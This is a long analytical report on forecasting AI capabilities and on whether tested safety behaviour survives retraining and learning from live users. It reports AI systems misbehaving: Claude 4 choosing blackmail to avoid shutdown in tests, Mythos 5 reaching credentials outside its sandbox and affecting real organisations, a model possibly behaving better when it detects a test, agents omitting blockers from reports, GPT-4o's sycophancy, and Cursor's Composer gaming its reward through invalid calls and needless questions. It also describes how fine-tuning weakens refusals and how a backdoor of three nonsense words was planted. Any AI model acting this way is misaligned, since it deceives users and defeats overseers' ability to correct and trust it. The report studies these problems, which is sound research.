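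For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

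The models are improving at this work too. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" on test design, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. People have to grade the work, and a few grades are not enough to show a trend.

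OpenAI found similarly uneven performance on its own researchers' tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A forecaster who knew only that the time horizon was a working week would have expected much better results.

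### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, has published an account of how one of her forecasts went wrong. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured on software tasks by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

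In March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast of AI time horizons already looked much too low. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Less than two months into the forecast, the record was halfway to her figure for December.

The measurement alone could not have proved that, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from barely better than Opus 4.5 to far above Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year. She relied more on the individual results. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

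If GPT-6 Astra's working week means about 40 hours, the November result was at the top of her first range and well below her second guess. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over. Results above a forecaster's 80th percentile should happen one time in five, so this result alone does not show that she was overconfident. At the current rate of growth, going from 24 to 40 hours takes less than three months.

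Cotra also doubts that time horizons will mean much once they reach several weeks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide up, but a month-long software project can usually be split into pieces. If every long project could be split this way, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size by sharing the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. But it could work for many projects. If it does, a steady trend in the time horizon would give little warning of a large change in what agents can do.

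### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers rarely run every model on every test, so a simple average would underrate models tested on the harder ones. The index estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Examiners use the same idea to compare students who took different exams.

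Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, so the new model added about four months' worth of progress at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this score was above the trend for earlier reasoning models, but call it "just one data point". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra provided a second a week later, when Epoch reported that it had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

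Small gaps between models on Epoch's index are uncertain. Epoch now calculates the probability that one model is more capable than another, and it gives GPT-6 Astra only a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5.

An average over many tests can also hide where the progress is. When Epoch AI analysed whether progress had sped up, it found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that models took without external tools. That may be because developers had not trained models for this set-up, or because there was only about a year of earlier data.

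In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to all such claims, arguing that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether raising a model's score from 169 to 174 is as large an improvement as raising it from 140 to 145. If the units vary in size, they could make a real acceleration look like a straight line, or make steady progress look like an acceleration. The objection is sound, but it matters less for specific forecasts. A developer that wants to know when a model will complete half of a set of hacking tasks doesn't need to know how much better that makes the model.

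### How experts and superforecasters did

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score.

The Institute also runs a forecasting panel called LEAP. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts and his own with actual results. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

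Some forecasts did predict faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's co-authors, found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. The table compares some of both groups' forecasts with the results.

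| What the forecast was about | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
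| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (*AI 2027*) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. But many of these misses have the same cause, so they are not all separate evidence. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster growth continued, so those forecasts were too low, but they would have been too high if growth had returned to the old trend.

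Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

### Errors of direction, timing and kind

Forecasters have generally expected scores to rise, and they have rarely been wrong about the direction. Hindsight Neglect is an exception. Scores on that task had been falling until GPT-4 reversed the decline.

Most of the recorded errors concern timing, and they vary widely in size. Cotra's forecast was off by a few months of progress. Todd expected models to score 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, and they had almost reached that score more than three years early. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median guess was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have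 solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate the speed of progress. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress was plausible for 2025, with time horizons of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours.

Forecasters make an error of kind when they fail to ask about the ability that turns out to matter, or misjudge what a known ability will lead to. Todd's forecast about open mathematical problems was partly an error of this kind. He gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

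Forecasting records cover only questions that somebody asked, so they can't show how often forecasters fail to anticipate a type of capability altogether. If a developer knows roughly how large errors in timing get, a wider safety margin can absorb them, but it can't absorb the arrival of a type of capability that nobody anticipated.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Extrapolating any of these trends means assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue at about the same pace. That assumption could fail if AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors.

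In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

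The next month METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which reached a very different conclusion about another company. METR estimated that AI abilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index accelerated 1.9-fold. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

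Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic let METR see confidential material, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate also depends on the index having units of equal size, which Lewis disputes.

Both reports could be right, since they describe different companies. Google DeepMind's position has also become less clear. According to The News International (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

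The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster research is going. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the work takes 55 per cent as long as before, so research goes 1.8 times as fast.

OpenAI also allows for bottlenecks in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than either of these measures. It says it met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is one of the few forecasts to come true on time, although OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured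 the result itself. Two months later, its agents working alone still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks.

Mowshowitz notes that simply extending METR's estimate would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimate could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The remaining bottleneck may well be judgment, such as choosing which experiment to run, and METR has the least data on that kind of work. If AI has doubled the pace at one leading company since October 2025, a line fitted to the past two years averages a slow period with a fast one, and forecasts that extend it will again be too low.

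## Does retraining keep the behaviour that was tested?

Faster progress means developers replace their models more often. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. Before a release, developers test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, admits its mistakes and accepts supervision. Retraining then changes the weights that produced those results, and developers can't learn from forecasts of ability whether the new version will still behave as the old one did.

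### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. OpenAI had not intended this behaviour, which researchers call sycophancy.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how it happened. Staff usually test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in one new version. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a score that combines several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal seemed reasonable,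 but people also tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

Other changes in the update involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user approval gives the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If one change raises user approval's share of the total from zero to 20 per cent, the honest reply still wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change raises that share to 40 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Someone who tested either change alone would have seen the honest reply win.

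OpenAI's pre-launch test results were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just trained the model to improve. That training had made the model flattering, and flattery could also earn it good ratings in the trial.

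Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had to choose between their impressions and its good test results, and it launched the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks its biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and user trials over the testers. This is easier to judge in hindsight, and nobody outside the company knows how often testers have had the same feeling about a version that turned out to be fine.

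OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it reduced the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates.

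In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's story about CodeBot, the system's refusals weaken because training favours satisfied users. GPT-4o became more agreeable for much the same reason, although the published accounts concern flattery, not refusals. The change was easy to catch because it was large and happened all at once. If it had been spread over a year of small updates, users would have had no sudden difference to complain about.

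### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

An earlier dispute was about whether an update had made a model less capable or had only changed how it answered. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked both versions whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. Half the numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason and just gave an answer, nearly always that the number was not prime. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

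Ordinary randomness can't explain changes of this size. On another mathematical task, 67.6 per cent of GPT-4's answers changed between the two versions. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that when Chen and colleagues put questions to the same version twice, it disagreed with itself only 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time. (This Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford, is not the one who studied scaling laws.)

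Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 numbers that were not prime, the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "not prime". Neither model usually did the divisions needed to check. The March model listed the possible factors and then gave an answer without testing them.

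They had a similar complaint about the programming test, which never checked whether the code was correct. It counted an answer as a failure if the code wouldn't run exactly as given, and the June version often failed because it added explanatory text around the code.

Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, and the 84 per cent figure comes from that fuller test. It doesn't answer the criticism, because the new numbers were much easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which had no factors below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the non-primes in that range are even or end in 5. A program that looked only at the last digit, and called every other number prime, would get all the primes and 67 per cent of the non-primes right, so it would also score about 84 per cent overall. The March model may have done more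 than that, but the score isn't evidence that it did.

Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the finding that the June version stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and they accept that this matters. A company may spend weeks finding prompts that work for its product, and it gains little from knowing that the model still has the ability if those prompts no longer bring it out. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

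These models are now old, but similar changes still occur. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which the provider can point to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Comparing two releases of a product can show that behaviour changed, but not why, because developers alter many things between releases. To find the cause, an experimenter can retrain one model in one known way and give it the same test before and after.

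Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, as a customer might do to improve a product. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection about pictures. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 requests that its maker's rules forbid, and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5, the most harmful rating.

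| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each collection has its own standing instructions. In every case, training unrelated to safety made the model help with forbidden requests far more often.

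Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may have forgotten some of its safety training, or that practice at being helpful may have worked against its tendency to refuse. Refusals weakened more for malware, fraud and political campaigning than for some other subjects, so a test that covered only a few subjects could have missed much of the damage. Training in larger steps, or on fewer examples at a time, generally made the damage worse.

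Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. Mixing in 1,000 lowered it to 22.1 per cent, still four times the original 5.5 per cent.

People who set out to remove a model's safeguards can weaken them much more than retraining does by accident. Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Qi and colleagues also trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when they ended with three nonsense words. It gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2 per cent of forbidden requests without the words and 63.3 per cent of those with them. Anyone who repeated the standard test, without those words, would have thought the model nearly as safe as the original.

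The exact rates come from tests of two models from 2023. The experiment also represents a customer's fine-tuning better than a developer's own updates, because a developer can repeat its full safety training on a new version. Customers usually can't, and they may assume that the developer's test results still apply.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Qi and colleagues saw an existing safeguard weaken, but retraining can also introduce new misbehaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, with no other instruction, and it began to misbehave on questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers now call emergent misalignment. The model asserted, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. Kaplan reports that the training had little effect when the team presented the same code as educational. The problem therefore depended partly on what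 the examples implied about why someone would write such code.

How often this happens depends on the model and the training data. According to Kaplan, Dickson repeated the experiment on nine open models and got misaligned answers 0.68 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent for the same models without the fine-tuning. The rate doubled when Dickson requested answers in a structured data format. A model that resists one kind of bad data may not resist another. Betley and colleagues found that models from the Qwen 2.5 family were relatively unaffected by training on insecure code, but Nghiem and colleagues later made one of them misaligned by training it on bad medical advice.

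Later work suggests that the training mostly brings out something already in the model. Giordani argues that it weakens existing alignment and doesn't teach new behaviour, and Galichin and colleagues find that it changes how strongly a model uses internal features it already had. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, find that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions would lead to misbehaviour from the model's internal activity before the fine-tuning. If that holds for larger models, developers might one day get some warning of misbehaviour before they retrain a model.

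Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code, but reward hacking can have a similar effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose work Kaplan also describes, studied a model that learned to cheat on its coding tasks during training. It became misaligned on six tests, including tests of sabotage. Safety training on chat conversations then made it look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

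In his own experiments, Kaplan found another way that a test can miss a change. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. He then asked, among other things, whether they would accept being stopped and whether they would seek more resources than a task needed. Training on harmful advice changed the models' behaviour far more than training on correct advice did.

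One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan doesn't think the model was hiding bad intentions, because its written reasoning was about as well behaved as its answers. Even filling the reasoning space with meaningless text seemed to hide part of the change. Businesses often turn reasoning down or off to save money, which could expose a change that the developer's tests missed.

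### Safety training that carries over

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, the right training might spread good behaviour in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes chosen blackmail in tests. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma. In one, for example, the model discovered that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair.

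They attribute the failure to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. Claude 4 is another example of safe behaviour failing to carry over, because the good behaviour it learned in those conversations did not extend reliably to its actions as an agent.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model declined to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But neither kind of training much improved the model's behaviour in separate audits. Such training can therefore mislead a tester, because it improves the test results while leaving most of the problem in place.

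A different set of examples worked much better. In these, the user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma, and the model, which had no tools and nothing to gain, gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model trained on it also did best in the separate audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

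The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. When the collection was large enough, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that had this training kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

That last result is the most relevant to updates, but the later training was itself meant to make the models harmless. The result doesn't show that the advantage would survive training with a different aim, such as winning users' approval or passing coding tests. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that. They also don't fully understand why the methods work, which makes it hard to predict when they will fail.

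### One version against the next

Behaviour can improve greatly between versions, as it did in Anthropic's recent models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent.

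The problem with Mythos 5 also appeared outside that test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the UK's AI Security Institute had left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

Still, the improvement is hard to interpret, partly because nobody outside Anthropic can tell which change to the training produced it. Mythos 5.2 also flagged possible tests more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39 per cent could have occurred because the model behaves better only when it detects a possible test.

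Not every version improved on the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model's results on the standard safety tests as "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. It also raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because the incidents in hacking tests had made Anthropic less certain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that "low" is right for Mythos 5.2, but thinks such ratings ultimately depend on the company's intuition.

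Counting only refusals can mislead here as well. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 but has stricter safeguards, and in early tests it blocked 55 per cent fewer requests than the old version. A researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that its safeguards had eroded. Anthropic says they are as strong as before, which could be true if most of the difference is harmless requests that the old version blocked by mistake. To find out, a tester has to count harmful and harmless requests separately.

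OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions. An average of all the tests might have shown almost no change.

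Jack Lindsey, writing for a research team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, sound more hopeful, but their account is compatible with Lindsey's. Most of the methods they tried first also had narrow effects, and they found the better ones by testing each method in situations that the training had not covered.

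### What a pass says about the next version

Before its training on pictures, Llama 2 gave the most harmful kind of reply to none of the 330 forbidden requests. By a standard statistical rule, a tester who sees no failures in 330 random trials can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.9 per cent. That limit applies only to the version tested. After one round of this harmless training, the rate was 18.8 per cent, about 20 times the limit.

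Most updates probably do much less damage than that, and a developer that repeats its safety training has good reason to expect the next version to behave similarly. But an update's apparent size is a poor guide to its effects. OpenAI had expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle. A failed test may not predict the next version's behaviour either, as Mythos 5.2 showed.

An old test result is more useful as a baseline. The developer can give the old and retrained versions the same questions and compare their answers. This also cancels out many of the judge's mistakes, because the judge makes the same ones both times. Kaplan warns that small changes are hard to detect. Suppose the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. On 1,000 questions, bad answers would rise from 4 to 9, and two runs of an unchanged model would differ by that much about one time in five. On 10,000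 questions, they would rise from 40 to 90, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Repeating the old tests would still not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o, because none of them measured sycophancy. Developers depend on people using the new version to notice changes that nobody has thought to measure. That takes days or weeks. Developers have that much time between ordinary releases, but not if their system learns from live users every few hours.

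## What happens when a system learns while people use it?

When a system learns from live users, they influence how its next version behaves, and some of them may mean harm. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example, although it is less clearly a case of learning than many people think.

### Tay

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote like a young American woman, and anyone could talk to it. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft said that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Within hours Tay was posting racist messages, and one tweet denied the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

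A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability.

The public evidence does not establish the common belief that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racism from its users. Many of the worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which posted sentences that users supplied. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether a programmer wrote this function, which would take only a few lines of code, or Tay learned it. Other offensive tweets, including the one about the Holocaust, did not involve the function. But in its launch statements, Microsoft did not specify whether conversations changed Tay's weights, went into stored notes, or did both.

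A similar Microsoft chatbot, Xiaoice, had held more than 40 million conversations in China by then, apparently without a major incident. Tay's second failure looks like an ordinary software fault. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online a week later, and it got stuck in a loop, telling people several times a second that they were too fast.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, the coding-tool company, has published a much clearer account of learning from live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains Composer, the model behind its coding agent, in five-step cycles.

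1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, collecting billions of tokens.
2. The company turns those responses into rewards, which depend partly on the edits Composer makes to users' code.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
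5. If the results are good, users get the new checkpoint.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short so that the feedback is about almost the same model that the company is now adjusting. Older feedback makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest but useful for a product with many users. They show that people were happier with the agent, which is roughly what the training aimed at, so they are weak evidence about anything else, including whether the code is correct, since an edit can also stay because nobody has noticed a bug in it.

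Composer also learned two ways to cheat. One involved tool calls, which an agent makes to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. On a task that Composer completes 30 per cent of the time, a real attempt scores an average of minus 0.4, while an invalid call loses no points. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

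Composer also learned to game its reward by asking needless questions. It lost points for bad edits but not for code it hadn't written, so it put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never penalized asking too much. Without a correction, the share of replies containing an edit would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

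Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because it can take advantage of every stage between the user's reaction and the final score. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in simulated training, where a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will not put up with cheating, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report.

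The argument works for cheating that annoys people. A programmer will soon tire of an agent that asks questions and writes no code. But few would complain about a security hole they hadn't noticed, or about an agent that had become more willing to help them write malware. GPT-4o's users initially seemed to like its flattery. Developers can also catch cheating in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. Cursor caught this using AI agents as monitoring tools.

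A five-hour cycle could also hide slow drift. It allows more than 30 updates a week. If each one lowered the rate at which Composer refuses harmful requests by 0.1 percentage points, two consecutive checkpoints tested on 1,000 such requests would differ by about one refusal, but after a week the rate would have fallen by more than 3 percentage points. Nobody has shown that this happens to Composer, and Jackson and colleagues do not report any refusal rates.

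### Four ways for an agent to change itself

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured refusals directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested agents before and after the agents changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). The researchers call it misevolution when such changes lead to harm that nobody intended. The table gives some of their results.

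| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a coding model with 7 billion weights | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights of an agent that operates a computer | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory of a coding agent | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow of a coding system | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

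The coding model had learned by a method called Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents programming problems, solves them and checks the answers by running the code. The method needs no harmful data. Three related models also became less safe. The declines on three general safety tests were smaller, often between 4 and 12 points, but they are unlikely to be due to chance because all four models declined on every test, one of which has more than 21,000 requests.

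A computer-using agent was trained on increasingly difficult tasks that it generated from its own failures. After training, it complied with a request to insert a horrifying picture into a video to frighten viewers on social media, which it had previously refused to do.

The agent in the table's third row kept the same weights. It worked through a set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. With those notes in its context, it refused about half of the requests for malicious code, down from nearly all.

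An agent can also learn from its memory to please people in ways that harm others. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a bad shortcut had earned good ratings. Leading models given these experiences often took the shortcut. One medical agent, whose past experiences showed reassurance working well, told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the past experiences, none of the models behaved unsafely.

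The researchers designed these experiments to give the agents an incentive to misbehave. In one simulated sale, they instructed the customer to give high ratings only to an agent that lied about the product. A company could create a reward that bad by accident, but the results do not show how often this happens.

Safety declined gradually in models that retrained themselves. In a simulated customer-service agent with memory, it collapsed at about round 60, soon after the agent gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. Each measurement used only ten questions, so the exact shape of the collapse is uncertain. That experience could plausibly have caused a sudden drop, though, because an agent can start following a new note in its memory immediately.

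The drop in refusals in the last row of the table may have a simple cause. An automatic search for a better coding workflow selected one that makes three attempts and combines them. If the system refused only when all three attempts were refusals, and the attempts were independent, a refusal rate of 36.3 per cent would fall to 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent. The measured rate was 5.6 per cent. Attempts by one model are not really independent, so the close match may be partly luck. But Shao and colleagues did see the system choose a more detailed harmful answer over a safer one.

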